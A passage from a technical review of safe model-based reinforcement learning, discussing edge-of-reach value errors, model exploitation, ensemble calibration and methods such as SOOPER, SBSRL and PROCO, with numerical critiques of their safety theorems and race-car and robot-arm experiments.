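| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
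| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods completely fail without model errors. This is true for the walker but too strong for the half-cheetah, where performance hardly dropped on two of the three datasets.

RAVL trains several Q-functions and uses their lowest estimate of the next state's value. The estimates differ most for states the Q-functions have not learned from, so taking the lowest one reduces the values of edge-of-reach states in particular. Penalties for model uncertainty had a similar effect by accident, because models also tend to be uncertain far from the recorded data, where most edge-of-reach states lie.

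Two further checks support the explanation. In the failed runs, the Q-values grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could justify them, but the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10. In a simple task where a point moves on a plane, the agent failed in the same way with perfect dynamics and ten-step rollouts. It learned the task when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

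The same mechanism could hide a failure that lies just beyond the end of a rollout. Suppose an unsafe action leads to a violation after 12 steps, and an SMBPO agent's rollouts last ten. With rewards between 0 and 1 and SMBPO's penalty, the violation has a value of −10.6, so the last imagined state has a value of at most −8.4. If the critic hasn't learned about this state and assigns it a value of 50, the unsafe action's value is overestimated by about 53. A larger C would not help, since the violation never appears in the imagined data. Lemma 3.1 and Theorem 3.1 exclude this error by assuming that the Bellman equation holds in every state, including the last one of a rollout.

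SMBPO's advantage over an offline method is that it keeps collecting real data. Once the agent has visited the overrated state, later rollouts can start there and reach the violation. In this example, though, the state is irrecoverable, so the visit that makes the correction possible also ends in a crash. Sims and colleagues leave the effect on online learning to future work. Dyna-SAuR needs no such guess at the border of its certain set, because it counts leaving the set as a failure.

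### Why planning finds the errors

An agent that optimises its behaviour in a learned model tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it can happen even when the model's estimates are right on average. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0 in reality, and the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is typically about 3.2 too high, and the agent picks that plan. With only ten plans, the expected error would be about 1.5. A more thorough search therefore makes the problem worse, and the error measured on randomly chosen actions understates the error on the actions an agent will take.

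*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment that fits this account. Its method takes a policy already trained with MBPO and adds planning with the learned model, cutting off an imagined rollout whenever any two models in the ensemble predict next states that are too far apart. On Reacher, a simulated arm task, the planner without this cut-off performed worse than the original policy. Exploitation of the model's errors is a plausible cause, though merely noisy predictions could also have lowered the score.

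*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy is better than another under one model and worse under the other. Worlds A and B are an example, since always going fast is better than always going slow in B and worse in A.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable in finite problems. Two models will rank some pair of policies in opposite order unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them assigns every policy the same value. This holds even among policies close to optimal. The theorem does not quantify the loss from a reversal, which may be negligible in many cases.

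A second theorem therefore ignores reversals unless each model sees a difference of more than ε between the two policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability at any step, no such reversal can occur as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.005 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is about 15, so γ can be at most 0.934. At γ = 0.99, the value SMBPO uses, the same guarantee requires the model to misplace at most about 0.01 per cent of the probability. The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma and assumes the worst case. As with the simulation lemma, a safety penalty weakens the bound, here by a factor of 1 + C.

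### Better predictions without better control

Most models are trained to minimise average prediction error, but an agent needs a model that leads to good decisions. Because of this difference, known as objective mismatch, a more accurate model is not always more useful.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compares MBPO with soft actor-critic, the model-free method it builds on, on two collections of simulated tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections use the MuJoCo physics engine and contain similar robots. MBPO matched or outperformed soft actor-critic on six Gym tasks. With the same settings, it did worse than soft actor-critic on most of the 15 Control Suite tasks, and on six of them it never improved on a random policy. ALM, which has a different design but also learns from imagined data, failed in the same way.

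Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used single-step rollouts, so compounding error cannot explain these failures. They measured the distance between the predicted and the true result, including the reward, as a percentage of the size of the true result. On the Gym tasks, this error settled well below 25 per cent. On the six failed tasks it stayed above 25 per cent, and on the two hopper tasks above 100 per cent, even for the model's training data.

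For two of the failed tasks, the researchers varied the size of the model and how it was trained. Some settings made the predictions more accurate, but none improved the policy. When they gave MBPO the true simulator, it learned on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not learn faster than soft actor-critic.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil originally concluded that the gap between the two collections was fundamental. Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), counted seven failed tasks instead of six and traced much of the gap to two details of the model's design.

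The first concerned the reward. MBPO's model predicts the reward together with the change in the state, and on the Control Suite their scales were so different that the reward had little influence on the model's training. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards collapsed towards zero. Since 95 per cent of the agent's training data came from the model, the critic learned to assign a low value to almost every action. An overall error figure can hide such a fault. If the true output is a vector of magnitude 10 that includes a reward of 1, a model that always predicts a reward of 0 and gets everything else right has an error of only 10 per cent.

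The other detail was that the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state, which made its predictions for the humanoid much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put rewards and states on the same scale and had the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO kept its good results on Gym and outperformed soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks, which neither change achieved alone.

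The repaired method still failed on the two hopper tasks. Removing the contact sensor from the hopper's observations let the method match soft actor-critic on one of them. The sensor's reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's normal distribution represents such jumps poorly.

These findings limit how far the SMBPO experiment generalises. SMBPO's models also predict rewards and next states together. Thomas and colleagues tested them on Gym-type robots, where MBPO works well, and left contact forces out of two robots' observations. Real safety violations often involve sudden contact, such as a fall or a collision, so the jumps that the hopper model failed to predict may matter more in safety problems than in ordinary ones. The version of the simulation lemma given earlier treats the model's rewards as exact, and the reward failure contradicts that assumption.

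### Tests of whether disagreement tracks error

Theorem 3.1 requires a calibrated model, but in practice agents rely on the ensemble's disagreement to show where predictions may be wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues show an example where this works, with both the true error and the disagreement low near the training data and high elsewhere. They add that the model must be flexible enough to represent the real dynamics.

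Eisele and colleagues checked Dyna-SAuR on CartPole using the models from the first five rounds of one training run. They compared each model with the simulator on two slices of the four-dimensional state space. One slice varied the cart's position and speed with the pole upright and still, and the other varied the pole's angle and speed with the cart at rest in the centre. Each slice had 81 by 81 states, and they tested 32 random actions in every state, for a total of about 420,000 comparisons per model.

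Wherever the ensemble's uncertainty was below Dyna-SAuR's threshold, the predicted next state was within 0.01 of the true one. Many predictions with uncertainty above the threshold were also accurate, so the threshold was cautious. A designer could get a calibrated set by adding a margin of 0.01 around each prediction below the threshold, but only for the states and actions in the test.

Neither slice contains states in which the cart moves fast while the pole leans, though such states are likely when the cart races to a goal near the end of its track. The test also covers only single steps, whereas Dyna-SAuR trains its filter on long rollouts. If each step added an error of 0.01 and the accumulated error grew by 10 per cent per step, the total could exceed the pole's permitted angle of 0.42 radians after 18 steps. This figure is pessimistic because a controller that steadies the pole would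 also slow the growth of the errors.

The initial data may also have helped. Eisele and colleagues replaced every second action with a random one while collecting them, to make the uncertainty estimates reliable. An agent that mostly repeats its preferred actions would give the ensemble much less varied data to learn from.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two descendants of MBPO, MACURA and M2AC, on the humanoid stand-up task. Both methods discard imagined data when the ensemble is too uncertain, and M2AC also lowers the reward for uncertain predictions. However, neither did better than a random policy until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the underlying model. The models in an ensemble all learn with the same training objective, which gave the reward too little weight, so they probably all learned the reward poorly and predicted similar values that were far too low.

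Conformal margins such as those of Zhou and colleagues are calculated from real outcomes, so they can reveal an error that all the models share, but only after the agent has acted.

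## Evidence from robots, recorded data and computer-using agents

In a simulator, an experimenter can undo a crash, start the robot from any state and compare each prediction with the true dynamics. A crash on a real robot may break something, and someone has to carry the robot back to the start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that model-based methods need resets while they learn, which real settings often do not allow.

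Robot trials test a learned model against real physical dynamics, but they are slow, so most consist of only a few runs. Recorded data can contain far more transitions, but they do not show what a new policy would do in states never visited by the policy that collected them.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a safe policy that earns little reward. This prior policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent look for higher reward as long as it can still safely return to the prior policy.

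The problem is a constrained MDP with a budget d for the expected discounted cost of an episode. Before each action, the agent checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d

where Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a once and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses. To make the estimate pessimistic, the agent adds a charge for model uncertainty to each imagined step, as CAP does.

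The agent trains its policy in imagined rollouts. A rollout ends whenever the check would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can collect more reward by staying in control. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because data from them can make the model less pessimistic. In simulation, the agent relied on the prior policy less and less as it learned. When Wendl and colleagues let rollouts continue past a handover, costs stayed high on both tasks they tried.

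### What the safety theorem covers

Theorem 1 of Wendl and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

- the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs change only at limited, known rates, and the dynamics are smooth enough for a Gaussian process;
- the model is calibrated in every episode;
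- the prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and in no state costs more than the best permitted policy.

The theorem also specifies how much to add to the cost for uncertainty, and this penalty can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier β of 2 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds about 5.9 to the cost of each step. The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks, which nobody has proved to be calibrated, and treats the size of the penalty as an adjustable setting.

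When transitions are random, the check can let the expected cost exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, discounting is negligible and the prior policy never incurs a cost. A risky manoeuvre costs 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, as might happen when a car with noisy steering passes close to an obstacle. Its expected cost is 0.9, so the check allows it. If the agent incurs no cost, the check allows another attempt. With two attempts, the expected cost is 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 1.35, which exceeds the budget, and with unlimited attempts it approaches 1.8.

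The agent should instead deduct the predicted extra cost of each manoeuvre from its budget, whatever the outcome. The first attempt would then use up 0.9 of the budget and rule out a second. If the cost estimates are exact, this keeps the expected total cost within the budget. The original check is sound if the transitions and the prior policy are both deterministic.

Even then, a cost budget is weaker than Thomas and colleagues' requirement that no violation ever occurs. In world A of the cruise example, suppose a crash incurs a one-time cost of 1, γ = 0.9, the budget is d = 0.1, and the prior policy always goes slow. At the start, "fast" has a discounted cost of 0.81, so the check blocks it. After 20 slow steps, the same crash adds only 0.9²⁰ · 0.81, or 0.0985, to the discounted sum, so the check allows it. A budget of zero does not help, because the sum can never be below zero, so the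 agent would follow the prior policy forever. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs, so a late crash counted in full.

### The race-car trials

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received new steering and throttle commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the actuators and the motion-capture system made the car's behaviour harder to predict.

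In the first trial, the prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

The second trial did not use a simulator-trained prior, although the policy from the first trial collected the data. Wendl and colleagues describe the 25,000 real transitions as roughly ten minutes of data (at 60 steps per second, the driving itself would take about seven). They trained a cautious policy on these transitions, lowering rewards and raising costs where the model was uncertain. SOOPER then improved this policy on the real car, again over five runs and within the budget.

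The car could have touched a tyre and still stayed within the budget. Each step within a tyre's radius adds the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so a contact at half the speed adds a quarter as much. Leaving the arena adds 1 per step. The results are averages over the five runs, so a bad run may not be visible in them. Even if none of the five runs had included a violation, the true share of runs with one could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

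Simulations support the result under a wider range of conditions. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies on deliberately inaccurate dynamics and then let SOOPER learn on the correct ones. It met the cost limit on all five tasks, with five runs each. It also stayed safe when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions ranging from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without disturbances.

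The prior policy also speeds up learning. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared this policy with a simple fallback that brakes the robot. Braking kept the robot safe, but the agent learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn a task policy from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes.

### Enforcing the limit in every model

A second race-car study, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to SMBPO's practice of averaging over its ensemble. Its method, SBSRL, looks for the policy with the highest task reward in the average model among those that meet the cost limit in every sampled model.

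SBSRL is less pessimistic than the Bellmin operator because it follows one model through a whole rollout. For the robot in the corridor, steering would therefore be either normal or reversed throughout each rollout, and the robot could plan to react to whichever it observes.

Vignola and colleagues first trained the agent on recorded trajectories from the real car and then let it continue learning on the car. The agent needed the five most recent measurements, 45 numbers in total, to cope with delays. Over three runs, SBSRL collected more reward than the initial policy and stayed safe throughout. A version that applied the limit only to the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. In the same comparison in simulation, with Gaussian processes and five runs on each of two tasks, the version that used only the average model violated the limit on both, while SBSRL never did.

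The race-car comparison is direct evidence that averaging over models can hide danger on real hardware. However, even three runs without violations would be compatible with violations in up to 63 per cent of runs.

The method's guarantee requires many more models than a practical ensemble contains. It relies on at least one random sample from the Gaussian process being very close to the true dynamics. Suppose a sample has a 5 per cent chance of being that close to the designer's initial model in each state variable. If the true dynamics differ from that model by as much as B = 2 in the theorem's measure, the guaranteed chance that a sample is close to the true dynamics is about 0.7 per cent for one variable and about two in a billion for four variables at once. The agent would then need about 1.4 billion samples to be 95 per cent sure of including a good one. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge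 that the number can be large but say far fewer samples were enough in practice.

Like SOOPER, SBSRL limits an expected total cost. Vignola and colleagues leave the safety of each individual state, as Thomas and colleagues define it, for future work. They also note that their method works in episodes and effectively requires manual resets.

### Robot arms that learn from cameras

The race car's designers could write down what counts as a collision, but it is harder to define a spill for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes an image-based safety filter for this task. Its world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, of which 1,000 contained random actions, 150 showed the arm picking up the bag safely, and 150 showed it spilling the sweets. The researchers labelled the visible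 failures by hand.

Deliberate failures are acceptable when the damage is minor, such as a few sweets spilled on a table. If the recorded data contain no example of a particular failure, a world model may predict a harmless outcome. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate this with a simulated car whose model was trained without examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would allow the manoeuvre.

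Seo and colleagues measure how much an ensemble disagrees about the transition that led to the imagined image, because the image looks familiar and comparing it with the training data would not reveal the error. They separate this disagreement from ordinary noise and, as in Dyna-SAuR, treat any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure. Their tests included a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it.

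They set the threshold by conformal prediction, using whole recorded trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. This limits how often the filter classifies familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how often it makes the opposite and more dangerous error, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

### Imagining failures that the records lack

Safety records often stop just before something goes wrong. If an operator halts a robot moments before a collision, the last recorded state is labelled safe even though it is irrecoverable, meaning the robot would have hit the obstacle if the operator had not stepped in. If an offline algorithm is trained only on such data, nothing in the data teaches it to avoid that state.

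Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a learned transition model to predict what would have happened next. Their method, PROCO, also uses a language model to turn a written safety rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The program has to be stricter than the rule. PROCO checks that it flags all of 100 known unsafe transitions and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe records. If either check fails, the language model revises the program, up to ten times.

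In one task, a robot had to keep more than 0.3 metres away from hazards. The first program used exactly this distance for hazards and flagged only 2 per cent of the safe records. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, so the third used 0.45 metres. In another task, a walking robot had to stay below a speed limit. A program with a 5 per cent margin missed two of the 100 unsafe examples because the robot's observations contained its speed only at the end of each step. The language model eventually raised the margin to 15 per cent.

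PROCO then starts imagined rollouts from recorded states, adds some random noise to the actions, and keeps only the rollouts that contain a violation. These branches supply failures that are missing from the records. The agent uses them to learn a danger value

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), max over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [ min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) ] }

where h is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. This is a close relative of the Bellmin operator with the signs reversed and, as in Dyna-SAuR's filter, without task rewards.

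### The failure horizon in the offline proof

Xue and colleagues make the same two assumptions as Thomas and colleagues, a bounded failure horizon H∗ and a calibrated model. If h is h_min in safe states and h_max in unsafe ones, every action in an irrecoverable state then has a danger value of at least

h_min + γ^(H∗) · (h_max − h_min)

This is positive when γ is close enough to 1. With h_min = −1, h_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is positive for failure horizons of up to 68 steps. Raising h_max to 10 extends the limit to 238 steps. The designer therefore faces the same exponential relationship as with the penalty C. The result also does not prevent safe states from receiving positive values too.

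The proof branches on every model in the ensemble at every step, so one branch is certain to match reality. Five models and ten steps give nearly 9.8 million branches for a single sequence of actions. The experiments used rollouts of only one step. The stricter safety program partly makes up for the short rollouts by enlarging the unsafe region, which brings it closer to the irrecoverable states.

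A second theorem allows for model error but understates its effect. It assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most δ at each step, and then uses δ as a limit on the misplaced probability. If a model gives a fair coin a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, the divergence is only 0.02, but the model misplaces 10 per cent of the probability. Using √(δ/2) as the limit instead corrects the theorem.

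### What the benchmarks show

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with three runs per task. They had removed all violations from the training records. The table scales reward so that 0 is the lowest return in the records and 1 is the highest. A task counts as safe if the average cost per episode is at most 10.

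| Method | Average reward | Average cost per episode | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 69.9 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 14.4 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 49.6 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 6.9 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 107.0 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 6.0 | 15 of 17 |

The costs fell sharply, but so did the rewards. The stated goal was zero cost, which the best version achieved on only two tasks. Xue and colleagues also prove that PROCO cannot make a policy less safe by causing it to underestimate danger. The proof covers the estimates, not the resulting behaviour, and the cost rose in three of the 51 comparisons. On the walking-robot task, for example, LSPC had a cost of zero on its own and 20.8 with PROCO.

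Further tests with FISOR help separate the contributions of the safety program and the transition model. Relabelling the records with the program, without imagined rollouts, reduced the average cost from 107 to 12.7. Using the program only on imagined rollouts reduced it to 10.1, and doing both reduced it to 6.0. Either use of the program alone removed most of the cost, and adding the transition model to relabelling roughly halved what remained.

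Longer rollouts, which the proof would call for, often worsened performance. In one button-pressing task, the cost rose from 11.5 with one-step rollouts to 103.6 with five-step rollouts. Performance did not decline in this way on the tasks with speed limits, where the model was more accurate. This pattern fits the earlier evidence on compounding error.

The records may also have been unusually useful. Xue and colleagues created them by deleting the unsafe parts of data that had included many violations, so states close to failure remained. Records from a careful human driver would contain far fewer such states, and one-step rollouts from those records would rarely reach a violation. The final policies ran only in simulation, where a mistaken safety estimate did no damage.

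A safety rule written in words could be useful for agents that operate a computer, since harms such as a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account cannot be expressed as distances. But PROCO's safety margin has no obvious equivalent for these agents. A robot 0.45 metres from a hazard is visibly closer to danger than one 3 metres away, but a computer one click away from deleting a file may look the same as usual, so the agent would have to predict the result of the click.
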